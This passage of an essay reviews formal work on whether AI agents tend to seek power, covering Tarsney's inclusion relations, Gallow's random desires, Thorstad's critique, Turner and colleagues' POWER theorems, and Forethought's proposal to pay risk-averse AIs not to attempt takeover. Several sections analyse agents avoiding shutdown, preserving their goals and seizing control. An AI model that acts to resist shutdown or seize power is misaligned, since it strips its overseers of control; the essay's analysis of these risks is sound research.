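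Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to value extra resources less and less, shows how strongly the result depends on the shape of the agent's utilities. Suppose a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and would get a payment if it didn't try. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, only a payment of more than half the universe will stop it from trying. If its utility for w dollars is instead 1 − e^(−0.01w), which levels off quickly, about $394 is enough, even if the system believes there is only a 51% chance that people will honour the offer. If it were certain of being paid, about $70 would be enough. Forethought notes that easy takeover is again an exception, because no payment will deter a system that is more confident of rebelling successfully than of being paid.

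None of this gives the probability that an agent with unknown goals will gamble when it will probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. Tarsney leaves that calculation to future research and warns that it would need well-motivated assumptions about the distribution of goals. For a crude estimate, suppose there are very many outcomes, with independent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that success is worth almost 1 to every agent. Suppose also that the status quo leads for certain to one outcome and failure to another. If the chance of success is p, a random agent gambles with probability (1 + p)/2, which is 55% when p is 10%. This is high because half of random agents prefer the outcome of failure to the status quo. If failure instead leads to the agent's worst outcome, it gambles with probability p, or 10%.

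A forecast of this kind therefore depends heavily on the symmetric draw of goals. An observer who treats "failure" as just another outcome ignores the agent's desire to avoid it. Gallow's version of Russian roulette has the same feature. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random goals is much more likely to play if it can commit to a plan at the start, since nearly all its possible plans begin with a round of roulette. It will risk its life for further choices because nothing in the draw makes death worse than any other ending.

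### Agents that dislike power

An agent may also dislike having power, regardless of what it could do with it. Tarsney accepts that this possibility would prevent any goal from being absolutely convergent, because an observer can't rule out an aversion strong enough to outweigh any gain. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's basic preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Tarsney suggests that, on balance, the agent might still be more likely to choose the more powerful position.

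Adding tastes of this kind to the first example supports the suggestion and, surprisingly, also makes small drawbacks matter much less. In this version, each agent's attitude to the larger position raises or lowers its value by up to 0.1, with every amount in that range equally likely. When there is no chance of losing control, a random agent chooses the larger position with a probability of about 64%, slightly less than before. At a 1% chance of losing control, the probability is still about 63%, compared with 33% without these tastes. Hardly any agent is now exactly indifferent, so a small drawback changes the choices of only the few who were close to indifference. A forecaster who believes that agents have such tastes, in both directions and in equal measure, should therefore expect small drawbacks to affect the forecast much less.

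Balanced tastes represent ignorance about what agents want, however, and real agents may lean one way. If every agent in the same example disliked the larger position by 0.05, only about 29% would choose it even if they had to give up nothing to get it. Training, upbringing or law could produce an aversion of that size, and Tarsney grants that the values of actual AI systems may predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

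### How much power?

Most people want more money than they have, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks that people who argue for catastrophic risk from AI overlook this difference in degree. Their arguments rely on a claim he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Even if power is useful and agents usually pursue it, this claim doesn't follow. Thorstad thinks most people avoid seeking world domination partly because they find it unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

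An argument for the stronger claim has to establish that the agent meets the condition for gambling. Suppose an agent would value complete control at 1 if it cared nothing for the people it disempowered, and values the status quo at 0.6. If the harm to them lowers the value it places on control by more than 0.4, it won't seize control even when success is certain. Having many routes to power doesn't change this, since every route ends in the result it dislikes. An AI system whose goals differ only slightly from ours may well care enough about disempowering people to refrain. Thorstad's example is a system that values people's drinking green tea a little too highly, and he points out that catastrophe would require much worse errors. The system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or have some other goal that it could advance far enough to outweigh that harm.

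Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, are sympathetic to a similar argument that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people in them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes the argument for an AI takeover more seriously, on the ground that extreme amounts of power or resources would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts.

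These positions are compatible if agents differ in how much they value the last increments of power. With the utility function in Forethought's first example, $394 gives an agent 98% of the utility it could get from owning the universe, so even a small aversion to disempowering others would keep it from doing so. A system that values every extra paperclip equally would gain as much from the second half of the universe as from the first.

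## Can real options be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals?

Even when gaining power requires no sacrifice, inclusion and interiority can rarely rank two options, because each option usually makes something possible that the other rules out. A student who goes to medical school may become a surgeon but probably won't become a concert pianist, and going to a conservatoire has the opposite effect. The same is true if the traveller has to choose between a ticket for Amsterdam or Bangkok and one for Bangkok or Cardiff. Each ticket covers a city that the other doesn't, so neither set of lotteries contains the other.

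Inclusion and interiority can't rank two options whose sets of lotteries don't overlap. The sets never overlap in what Gallow calls "grand world" decisions, in which every outcome includes a record of what the agent chose, unlike "small world" decisions, in which the same outcome can follow from different choices. Gallow thinks real agents face grand world decisions. For example, an agent may prefer not to know what the future holds, and then a prize it picked and the same prize won by luck are different outcomes to it.

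### Relabelling the outcomes

Tarsney therefore proposes two wider relations, which ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. If Amsterdam and Cardiff swap names, the ticket for Amsterdam or Bangkok becomes the ticket for Cardiff or Bangkok. An observer who knows nothing about the traveller's tastes has no reason to call either ticket more powerful.

Under permuted inclusion, position t has at least as much power as position s if some relabelling of the outcomes turns L(s) into a subset of L(t). Position t has strictly more power if L(t) also contains anything outside that subset. Under permuted interiority, the relabelled set must lie in the interior of L(t).

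According to Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. Weak convergence is easy to show when the relabelling is a swap. For every traveller who prefers one of the two tickets, there is an equally likely traveller whose utilities for Amsterdam and Cardiff are swapped, and who prefers the other ticket. A random agent is therefore equally likely to choose either. Adding lotteries to one of the sets can't make its best lottery worse, so the agent is still at least as likely to choose the larger set.

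Tarsney uses a counterexample to show that the agent need not be more likely to choose it.

| Position | Lottery | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | The only one | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| t | First option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| t | Second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the names Amsterdam and Bangkok turns the lottery in s into the first option in t, so t has strictly more power by permuted inclusion. But everyone who prefers Amsterdam chooses s, everyone who prefers Bangkok chooses t, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second option in t gives Bangkok a higher probability than the first does, so it benefits only travellers who would have chosen t anyway.

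Proposition 4 is that permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose position s sends the traveller to Amsterdam with probability 60% and to each of the other two cities with probability 20%. Position t gives Bangkok 60% and the others 20% each, but also lets the traveller move up to 5 percentage points from any city to any other. Everyone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam chooses t. So does anyone who prefers Amsterdam by less than one-eighth of the gap between their best and worst cities, because they gain more from moving those 5 points than they lose from swapping the odds of Amsterdam and Bangkok. People who prefer Amsterdam by more than that choose s. If utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, a random agent chooses t with probability 13/24, or about 54%.

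Tarsney states both propositions for every relabelling, but they can fail when the relabelling moves three outcomes round in a circle. Suppose each traveller cares about reaching one particular city, and every city is equally likely to be that one.

| Traveller wants only | Lottery 1: 50% Amsterdam, 30% Bangkok, 20% Cardiff | Lottery 2: 20% Amsterdam, 50% Bangkok, 30% Cardiff |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.5 | 0.2 |
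| Bangkok | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cardiff | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Relabelling turns either lottery into the other, so each has at least as much power as the other by permuted inclusion. Proposition 3 then implies that travellers are equally likely to choose either, but two-thirds choose lottery 2. If each traveller cares only about avoiding one city, two-thirds choose lottery 1 instead. Those travellers would still choose lottery 1 even if lottery 2 let them adjust the odds very slightly in any direction, which contradicts Proposition 4. Adding a few travellers with every other taste makes the draw regular and barely changes these figures.

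Both propositions hold for relabellings that only swap outcomes in pairs. Alexander Turner and colleagues impose this restriction in a related model from 2021, which Thorstad examines in detail. If permuted inclusion and interiority are to predict choices, they therefore rank fewer pairs of positions than Tarsney claims.

### Two positions that no complete ranking can order

Proposition 5 is that no ranking of all positions is instrumentally convergent, even weakly. A simple version of the proof uses two travel agencies. The veto agency lets the traveller rule out one of three cities, then tosses a fair coin between the other two. The wish agency lets the traveller name a city, then books it with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5.

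| Traveller | Utilities of the three cities | Veto agency | Wish agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

1. An easily pleased traveller only needs to avoid one bad city. The veto agency guarantees this, while the wish agency leaves a 1/5 chance of going there.
2. A hard-to-please traveller needs to reach one good city. The wish agency gives a 3/5 chance of this and the veto agency only 1/2.
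3. Suppose 99% of travellers are easily pleased, with each city equally likely to be the bad one, and the utilities of the other 1% are spread evenly over all the possibilities. This draw is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform, and at least 99% of travellers choose the veto agency. If 99% are hard to please instead, at least 99% choose the wish agency.
4. A complete ranking has to put one agency at least as high as the other. Whichever it is, there is a permissible draw of goals for which nearly everyone chooses the other agency.

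Relabelling can't help here, because the two agencies treat all the cities alike and so offer the same lotteries after any change of names.

Which agency is better for a traveller depends on how much they value their second-best city. If the best city is worth 1, the worst 0 and the other x, the veto agency is worth (1 + x)/2 and the wish agency (3 + x)/5, so the veto agency is better when x is above 1/3. That holds for two-thirds of travellers if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, but Tarsney's three conditions do not determine this share.

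Tarsney describes other agents that want different kinds of power. An agent that values all but a few outcomes about equally wants influence over those few. An agent that finds about half of all outcomes good and the rest bad mainly wants to reach one of the good ones.

### What a single number assumes

Any numerical measure of power ranks every pair of positions, so Proposition 5 applies to all such measures. Tarsney considers one that seems to involve no goals. It finds the highest probability the agent can give to ending up in each set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. Three cities form eight sets, including the empty set and the set of all three. The veto agency can give any one city a probability of 1/2 and any two cities 1, so it scores (0 + 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1 + 1)/8, or 0.6875. The wish agency can give any one city 3/5 and any two 4/5, so it scores 0.65.

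But the probability of reaching a set of cities is also the expected utility of a traveller who values those cities at 1 and the rest at 0. The measure is therefore the average value of a position to eight equally likely travellers, of whom three value two cities, three value only one, and two value all or none and so don't care where they go. The veto agency scores higher because each traveller who values two cities gains 0.2 from it, while each traveller who values one loses only 0.1.

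Many other measures work in a similar way. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that certain preferences for larger menus are equivalent to uncertainty about one's own future tastes. Dekel and colleagues proved a sharper result for menus of lotteries, in a 2007 correction to their earlier work. Suppose a ranking of menus meets these conditions:

- It ranks every pair consistently and doesn't treat all menus as equal.
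- It is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps as menus change.
- Adding lotteries to a menu never lowers its rank.
- If one menu ranks above another, mixing both with a third menu in the same proportions preserves their order.

Then some weighted collection of utility functions generates the ranking, and a menu's score is the weighted average of the best expected utility it offers under each function. Anyone who ranks positions this way is in effect assigning weights to possible goals.

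These weights need not be probabilities. Sadowski (2013) notes in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard representations can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. Doubling the weight on travellers who love Cardiff has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the strength of their love for it.

Some measures don't meet the mixing condition. One is the share of the triangle's area that a position covers, which is 25% for the veto agency and 16% for the wish agency. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, cover such measures too by showing that any numerical measure that never falls when options are added equals the value of the menu to an extremely pessimistic agent who is unsure of its own future tastes. This doesn't require a probability for each taste, but it still involves assumptions about which tastes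 are possible and what is at stake in each. The area is also an inaccurate forecast for a population of hard-to-please travellers.

POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, averages over a stated distribution of rewards, so its assumption about goals is explicit. Oberman's ordering needs no such assumption, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

Even with the right distribution of goals, an option's average value may not predict which option most agents choose. If 60% of travellers are hard to please and 40% are easily pleased, the veto agency is worth 0.70 on average and the wish agency 0.68, yet 60% of travellers choose the wish agency. This happens because the average reflects how much each traveller gains, while the choice depends only on which agency each traveller prefers.

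In some cases, no score could always be higher for the option that most agents prefer. Rotating the cities in lottery 2 once more gives lottery 3, with a 30% chance of Amsterdam, 20% of Bangkok and 50% of Cardiff. Among travellers who each want only one city, two-thirds prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, two-thirds prefer lottery 3 to lottery 2, and two-thirds prefer lottery 1 to lottery 3.

### When one position nearly includes another

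A less ambitious aim is to limit how much an agent could lose by taking one position instead of another. The following bound is not from Tarsney's paper. Suppose every lottery in L(s) can be turned into a lottery in L(t) by moving at most e of probability between outcomes (that is, the total-variation distance between the two is at most e). Then no agent with utilities between 0 and 1 loses more than e in expected utility by taking t instead of s.

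The proof is one half of the argument that a position's value changes smoothly. L(t) contains a lottery within e of the agent's best lottery in L(s), and this lottery is worth at most e less than the best one in L(s).

Inclusion is the special case in which e is zero. The smallest e that works is the largest loss that any such agent could suffer, so the bound can't be improved without knowing something about the agent's goals. Dekel and colleagues use the closely related fact that, when utilities are suitably scaled, the distance between two sets of lotteries equals the largest gap between the best expected utilities they offer.

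The bound lets us compare the two agencies, which inclusion does not. Any lottery from the wish agency is within 0.1 of one from the veto agency, but some of the veto agency's lotteries are 0.2 from the nearest one at the wish agency. A traveller can therefore lose at most 0.1 by choosing the veto agency and at most 0.2 by choosing the wish agency. This gives an adviser who knows nothing about the traveller's tastes some reason to recommend the veto agency. A forecaster can't use the bound this way, because a hard-to-please traveller will choose the wish agency however small the difference.

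The bound is also useless when the options lead to entirely different outcomes. If the flexible ticket costs one cent more than the fixed one, and a modeller treats being a cent poorer as a different outcome, e is 1. To get a useful figure, the modeller has to assume that a cent changes no outcome's utility by more than some small amount d. The largest possible loss is then e + d, with e calculated as if the prices were equal. That assumption is very plausible, but it is about the agent's goals.

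### What random desires favour

Gallow makes stronger assumptions than Tarsney about how chance selects an agent's goals, and gets more definite results. *Instrumental Divergence* assumes that every outcome has the same expected utility, that each outcome's utility is distributed symmetrically around that average, and that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. The last condition excludes a population of hard-to-please travellers, since anyone who learned that such a traveller valued Amsterdam at 1 could infer that the traveller valued Bangkok and Cardiff at 0.

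They also settle the choice between the two agencies. If the three cities are the only outcomes, the second-best city is equally likely to be closer in value to the best or the worst. So it is worth more than 1/3 at least half the time, which means a random agent is at least as likely to choose the veto agency as the wish agency.

Gallow proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This applies to a single choice between lotteries, with no later choices. For example, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer an act that leads to its destruction as one that leads to its survival.

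With three or more acts, some may be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow shows that, in grand world decisions where the utilities follow the same normal distribution, agents are more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because an act with many possible results averages over many utilities and so is seldom very good or very bad. For example, if one act has a certain result, another is a fair coin toss between two results, and a third spreads its probability evenly over a vast number of results, a random agent chooses the first about 40% of the time, the second 35% and the third 25%. Gallow also proves that every act in a grand world decision among n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

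Agents also tend to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%. This is a case of permuted inclusion by a swap, because exchanging today's prize with any later one turns the set of prizes the agent could get by stopping into a subset of those it could get by waiting. However, an act may allow more choices without making the agent any safer, as in Gallow's example of Russian roulette.

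The remaining tendency is for agents to preserve their own desires. Suppose an agent that changes its desires will choose a, while one that keeps them can choose a or b. Even if the agent cares about the change itself, two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

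Gallow finds no general tendency for random agents to seek survival, resources, technology or better cognition. An agent that improves its own cognition may even leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. The tendencies that do exist don't make any particular act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. Eliminating people, for instance, might leave such a machine with fewer choices, since other agents often create new decisions for it to make.

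That conclusion depends on how goals are assumed to be drawn, as do Tarsney's more favourable results. Thorstad takes Gallow's work as evidence that establishing dangerous power-seeking requires substantial assumptions about what agents want and how they came to want it. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes someone who would rob her, but it doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to reassign the values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

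Another of Thorstad's examples concerns Turner and colleagues' model, in which most relabellings of an agent's rewards favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose designers replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most relabellings favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, designers have an easy safeguard. Thorstad is inclined to think that agents would instead regard all of Dreamland as much the same, in which case the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether an agent will choose it. A symmetric draw of goals can't represent such an agent, because it treats two ways of counting sheep as no more alike than counting sheep and conquering a country.

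## Do power measures depend on the time horizon and on how the world is described?

Tarsney's decision trees end after a finite number of steps, and the agent cares only about the final outcome. Many agents collect rewards as they go, with no fixed end. The usual model for them is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action.

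*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses these processes to prove the theorems about power that later writers have discussed most. The theorems in the version published in 2021 are considerably broader.

Suppose a traveller can move at most once a year and gets a yearly reward that depends on where they are. They can settle permanently in Amsterdam now, or spend a year at a language school and then settle permanently in Bangkok or Cardiff. Let a be the yearly reward in Amsterdam, s the reward for the year at the school, b the yearly reward in the better of the other two cities, and δ the discount factor, as in repeated games. The total discounted reward is then a/(1 − δ) for choosing Amsterdam and s + δb/(1 − δ) for choosing the school. Oberman notes that the discount factor sets an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − δ) periods, which is 10 periods when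 δ is 0.9 and 100 when δ is 0.99.

Turner and colleagues describe each plan by how often it visits each state, discounting later visits by a factor of δ per step. These discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − δ), so multiplying them by 1 − δ gives weights that add up to 1, like the probabilities in a lottery. A plan's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward multiplied by its discounted visits. A Markov decision process therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries over states, and much of the reasoning about inclusion and relabelling still applies.

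### How to calculate POWER

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, δ) = (1 − δ)/δ × average of [V(s, δ) − R(s)]

where V(s, δ) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average is over the possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The remaining rewards have weights δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ)/δ makes those weights add up to 1. Without this scaling, POWER would grow without limit as δ approached 1.

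Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If a state leads only to one city, where the agent must stay forever, then V − R is δr/(1 − δ), where r is that city's reward. POWER is then the average of r, which is 1/2. If the agent can choose among n cities, it picks the one with the highest reward. The probability that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ, so the highest reward averages n/(n + 1), and this is the state's POWER.

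| Permanent resting places one step away | POWER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 10/11 |

### What the theorems establish

The 2019 theorems assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Without that assumption, a distribution could be chosen to favour any action. The 2021 theorems drop the assumption and concern "most" reward functions, where Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting.

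Suppose the three cities have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the cities. In the four where Amsterdam is not the best, a patient enough traveller goes to the school. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many relabellings favour it as favour the opposite. The same definition works for a probability distribution over reward functions. A distribution tailored to favour Amsterdam is then only one of its relabellings, which also include some tailored to favour Bangkok or Cardiff.

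One main theorem holds for every discount factor and compares two actions that lead to separate regions, each reachable only through that action. If the first region contains a copy of the second, obtained by swapping some states in pairs, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. A companion result is that a state with more options in this sense has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

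Thorstad explains this with an example from Turner and colleagues. An agent can go right, go left or shut down. The right-hand room has two connected states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of its states. Shutdown is a single state with no way out. Most reward functions therefore favour right over left and left over shutdown. An agent that gets 3 from shutdown and at most 2 from any other state will shut itself down, but if the 3 is swapped with the reward of a state in the right-hand room, the agent will go right instead.

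One region contains a copy of another only if the two match step by step, which is a strict condition. Another theorem is only about where agents end up. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two suitably separate sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern might be staying in one place or going round a loop. In particular, they tend not to end up staying in any given place.

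Turner and colleagues apply this idea to a small grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the agent can rest in any of 11 states. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each state is best for 1/11 of reward functions. If one of those states represents shutdown, sufficiently patient agents avoid it for 10/11 of reward functions, "no matter how complex the preventative action". Avoiding shutdown is very different from taking resources away from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to do the latter, and Thorstad objects that they give little argument for it.

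### Short and long horizons

An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next reward. In their two-room example, Turner and colleagues observe that such an agent is equally likely to go left or right, because the first state in each room has the same distribution of rewards.

The preference for more options grows gradually from there as δ increases. The traveller chooses the school if Amsterdam's reward is less than (1 − δ)s + δb. A reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability x of being less than a number x in that range, so the probability of choosing the school is the average of that expression, (1 − δ)/2 + 2δ/3, which simplifies to 1/2 + δ/6. This is 50% when δ is 0, 58% when δ is 0.5, and almost two-thirds when δ is close to 1.

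Avoiding shutdown may take much longer than a year at a language school. Suppose an agent can shut down now, or take 100 steps and then choose among ten other resting places (these figures are not from the paper). The rewards for shutdown and for each of the ten places are independent and uniformly distributed. The steps may have random rewards of the same kind or no reward.

| Discount factor | Avoids shutdown if the steps have random rewards | Avoids shutdown if the steps have no reward |
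|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50.0% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 65.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Approaching 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

For a fixed number of steps, the limit as the discount factor approaches 1 is a good guide to agents that are patient enough. But the complexity of preventing shutdown is irrelevant only at that limit. With any discount factor below 1, adding steps eventually brings the first share down to one half and the second almost to zero.

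The distribution of rewards also matters more when agents are short-sighted. In an example from the 2019 version, high rewards are more common than low ones and the discount factor is 0.12. More than half of optimal agents prefer a state with no further choices to a path that leads to a choice. A single reward from this distribution is above average more than half the time, while the path's value combines several rewards and so tends to stay nearer the average.

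The horizon can also change which of two states has more POWER. A state that leads directly to a choice of two cities has POWER 2/3 whatever the discount factor δ. A state that leads to a year of waiting and then a choice of three cities has POWER 1/2 + δ/4. The state with three cities therefore has more POWER only when δ is above 2/3.

This reversal is gradual, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in the discount factor δ, including at the limit of 1. They also show that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the states' POWER differs by less than (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 0.01 when δ is 0.99.

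Choices are harder to approximate than POWER. In the 2019 version, Turner and colleagues proved that the probability that an action is optimal is also continuous if rewards are independent and have a continuous distribution. Their 2021 theorem about average reward covers many more distributions, but they leave the matching claim about optimal behaviour near the limit to future work.

Ties are one obstacle. Suppose a traveller gets a reward of 1 for each year in Amsterdam or Bangkok and nothing anywhere else. Both cities give the same long-run average, so a traveller who cares only about that average is indifferent between settling in Amsterdam and going to the school. With any discount factor below 1, the traveller goes straight to Amsterdam, because a year at the school earns nothing.

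Empowerment, an alternative measure from information theory, has a different problem with horizons. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe n steps later. In a deterministic, fully observable environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and that empowerment may not converge as n grows.

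For example, suppose an agent in a hall must repeatedly enter one of two rooms and then return to the hall. Its empowerment is one bit over an odd number of steps, because it could end in either room, and zero over an even number, because it must end in the hall. If rewards are uniformly distributed, POWER approaches 7/12 as the discount factor approaches 1. POWER also requires a horizon, but it uses the agent's own, which an observer may not know.

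### When seeking POWER is a detour

Even among very patient agents, most may choose a state with less POWER. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3, both for a discount factor of 1 and uniformly distributed rewards. But going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, and going north is optimal for only the other third.

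Adding a railway to the traveller's map gives the same figures. Suppose people in Amsterdam can now take a train to the language school and go on to Bangkok or Cardiff. Amsterdam's POWER rises from 1/2, when it was a dead end, to 2/3 + δ²/12, where δ is the discount factor. The new value is higher than the school's 2/3 whenever δ is above zero, and it approaches 3/4 as δ approaches 1.

Yet the railway doesn't change any traveller's first move. Those who preferred Amsterdam to the school still go there and stay. Those who preferred the school could now stop in Amsterdam on the way, but they don't, because they would spend an extra year somewhere they like less than where they are going. The share that chooses Amsterdam is still 1/2 − δ/6, which falls to a third as δ approaches 1.

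At the limit, an agent that maximises average reward loses nothing by wasting a year. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it goes to Amsterdam whenever that is the best city and half the time otherwise, which gives a probability of 2/3. Just below the limit, the probability is 1/3. The probabilities for the flexible ticket were also 2/3 when it was free and 1/3 when it cost a cent, and here the delay has the same effect as the cent.

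The theorem about separate regions doesn't apply to this map, because travellers can reach Bangkok and Cardiff both from Amsterdam and directly from the school. It does apply to shutdown if an agent that has shut down can't reach any of the states that a running agent can.

### Replacing shutdown with Dreamland

Engineers rarely write out a complete model of a real task. Turner and colleagues suggest that they don't need to defend any particular model, because there is no reasonable model with a shutdown state in which most patient agents would accept shutdown. Thorstad challenges this claim with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that replaces the shutdown state.

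Suppose the agent can rest in any of k states in Dreamland or any of ten states outside it. If all the rewards are independent and identically distributed, a very patient agent enters Dreamland with probability k/(k + 10), which is 9% when k is 1, 50% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 990. With uniform rewards, the entrance to Dreamland has POWER k/(k + 1) if every state inside is one step away. An agent that can only choose which of 99 sheep to count then has POWER 0.99, while one that can choose any of the ten places outside has POWER 0.91.

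If the agent instead values every state in Dreamland equally, roughly as Thorstad expects, and that shared reward is drawn like any other, Dreamland is the best option for 1/11 of reward functions, however large it is. The forecast can therefore be anywhere from about 9% to nearly 100%, depending on how the rewards in Dreamland are related, which the map of states and actions doesn't determine.

Turner and colleagues mention more realistic goals, such as cleaning a room, making coffee or creating a vaccine. An agent with one of these goals gets nothing from counting sheep, so it would stay out of Dreamland, which makes Dreamland less promising as a safeguard. But the agent stays out because of what its goal rewards, and would do so even if Dreamland had a million times as many states as the world outside.

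### Models that record everything

Turner quotes another objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. A forum version of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, attributes it to a commenter called ofer. In ofer's example, a student writes about every action they take in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the description of each state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The map of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and every state has the same POWER.

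For example, suppose an agent can shut down, or survive and turn a lamp red or green in each of ten rounds. After shutdown the lamp stays dark. Suppose also that every distinguishable result is equally likely to be the agent's favourite.

| What the agent's goal can depend on | Results after shutdown | Results after surviving | Probability of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final colour | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
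| The sequence of colours | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| The colours and the buttons pressed, including presses after shutdown | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

Recording more about the world can therefore strengthen the preference for survival or remove it. The preference disappears in the last row because the agent can still use its buttons to control the record after shutdown, even though they no longer do anything else. If the record stopped at shutdown, the probability of surviving would return to 99.9%.

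In the forum discussion, Turner accepted that most goals defined over such a record wouldn't favour any particular kind of action, but pointed out that the record must keep registering the agent's choices even after the agent is blown up. A security camera in the room would not do that.

Turner also argued that the old goals still apply when the model changes. A goal that depended only on the lamp still depends only on the lamp when the model includes a record of button presses, so the agent behaves as before. The preference disappears only if the modeller also draws a new set of goals, with a separate reward for each possible record.

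The commenter replied that a log is a tiny part of the world and shouldn't change what most goals favour. They added that complete records may not be so artificial. If a world's laws are deterministic and reversible, a full description of its present state also determines its past, so it records everything the agent has done, as long as different actions have different effects.

### Who decides what counts as a state?

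Turner's main reply in *MDPs are not subjective* is that modellers can't describe the states however they like. An agent playing *Pac-Man* receives certain inputs, such as images of the game screen, and sends certain outputs to the computer. These inputs and outputs, together with the rules of the game, determine the Markov decision process, provided that the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest action.

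Being unsure how an agent encodes the world doesn't justify assuming any encoding one likes. A critic might suggest, for example, that being caught by the red ghost is really "5 googolplex different terminal states". Turner answers that this is a factual claim about the agent's inputs, and that it is false. If it were true, designers could give each of those states its own reward, and optimal agents would tend to die immediately because they would have so many terminal states to choose from.

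This is a good answer for an agent that already exists, but whoever builds the next one still has to choose an encoding. One engineer might give the agent with the lamp only the present colour as its input, and another might include the whole sequence of colours so far. For randomly drawn goals, the probability of surviving is 66.7% with the first design and 99.9% with the second, although the lamp and the buttons are the same. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the design has to allow for both.

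Fixing the encoding also does not settle which goals an agent is likely to have. Oberman says that POWER builds in the assumption about goals that critics blame for the theorems' results, and the Dreamland and lamp examples support those critics. Drawing goals in a way that treats all states alike still depends on which states the modeller lists, because adding states adds possible goals.

Tarsney's inclusion relation is less sensitive to how the world is described. Splitting an outcome into several finer ones can destroy a ranking, as when a modeller treats being a cent poorer as a different outcome, but it can't reverse a strict ranking. Suppose position t offers everything s offers, plus a lottery x that s lacks. If s offered everything t offers under the finer description, it would offer a detailed version of x. Merging the finer outcomes would turn that version back into x, which s doesn't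 offer. Under permuted inclusion and POWER, splitting outcomes can reverse a strict ranking, and both measures rank a large enough Dreamland above the world outside.

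## Do the results hold for agents that are not optimal?

Tarsney's propositions and the theorems about POWER concern agents that always find their best option. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is seldom true of agents that learn. In most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation, and in complicated environments even systems that outperform people rarely behave optimally. Turner and colleagues still expect their main conclusions to hold for such agents, and they note that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, aim to bring learned behaviour closer to the optimum.

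### Options an agent can't find

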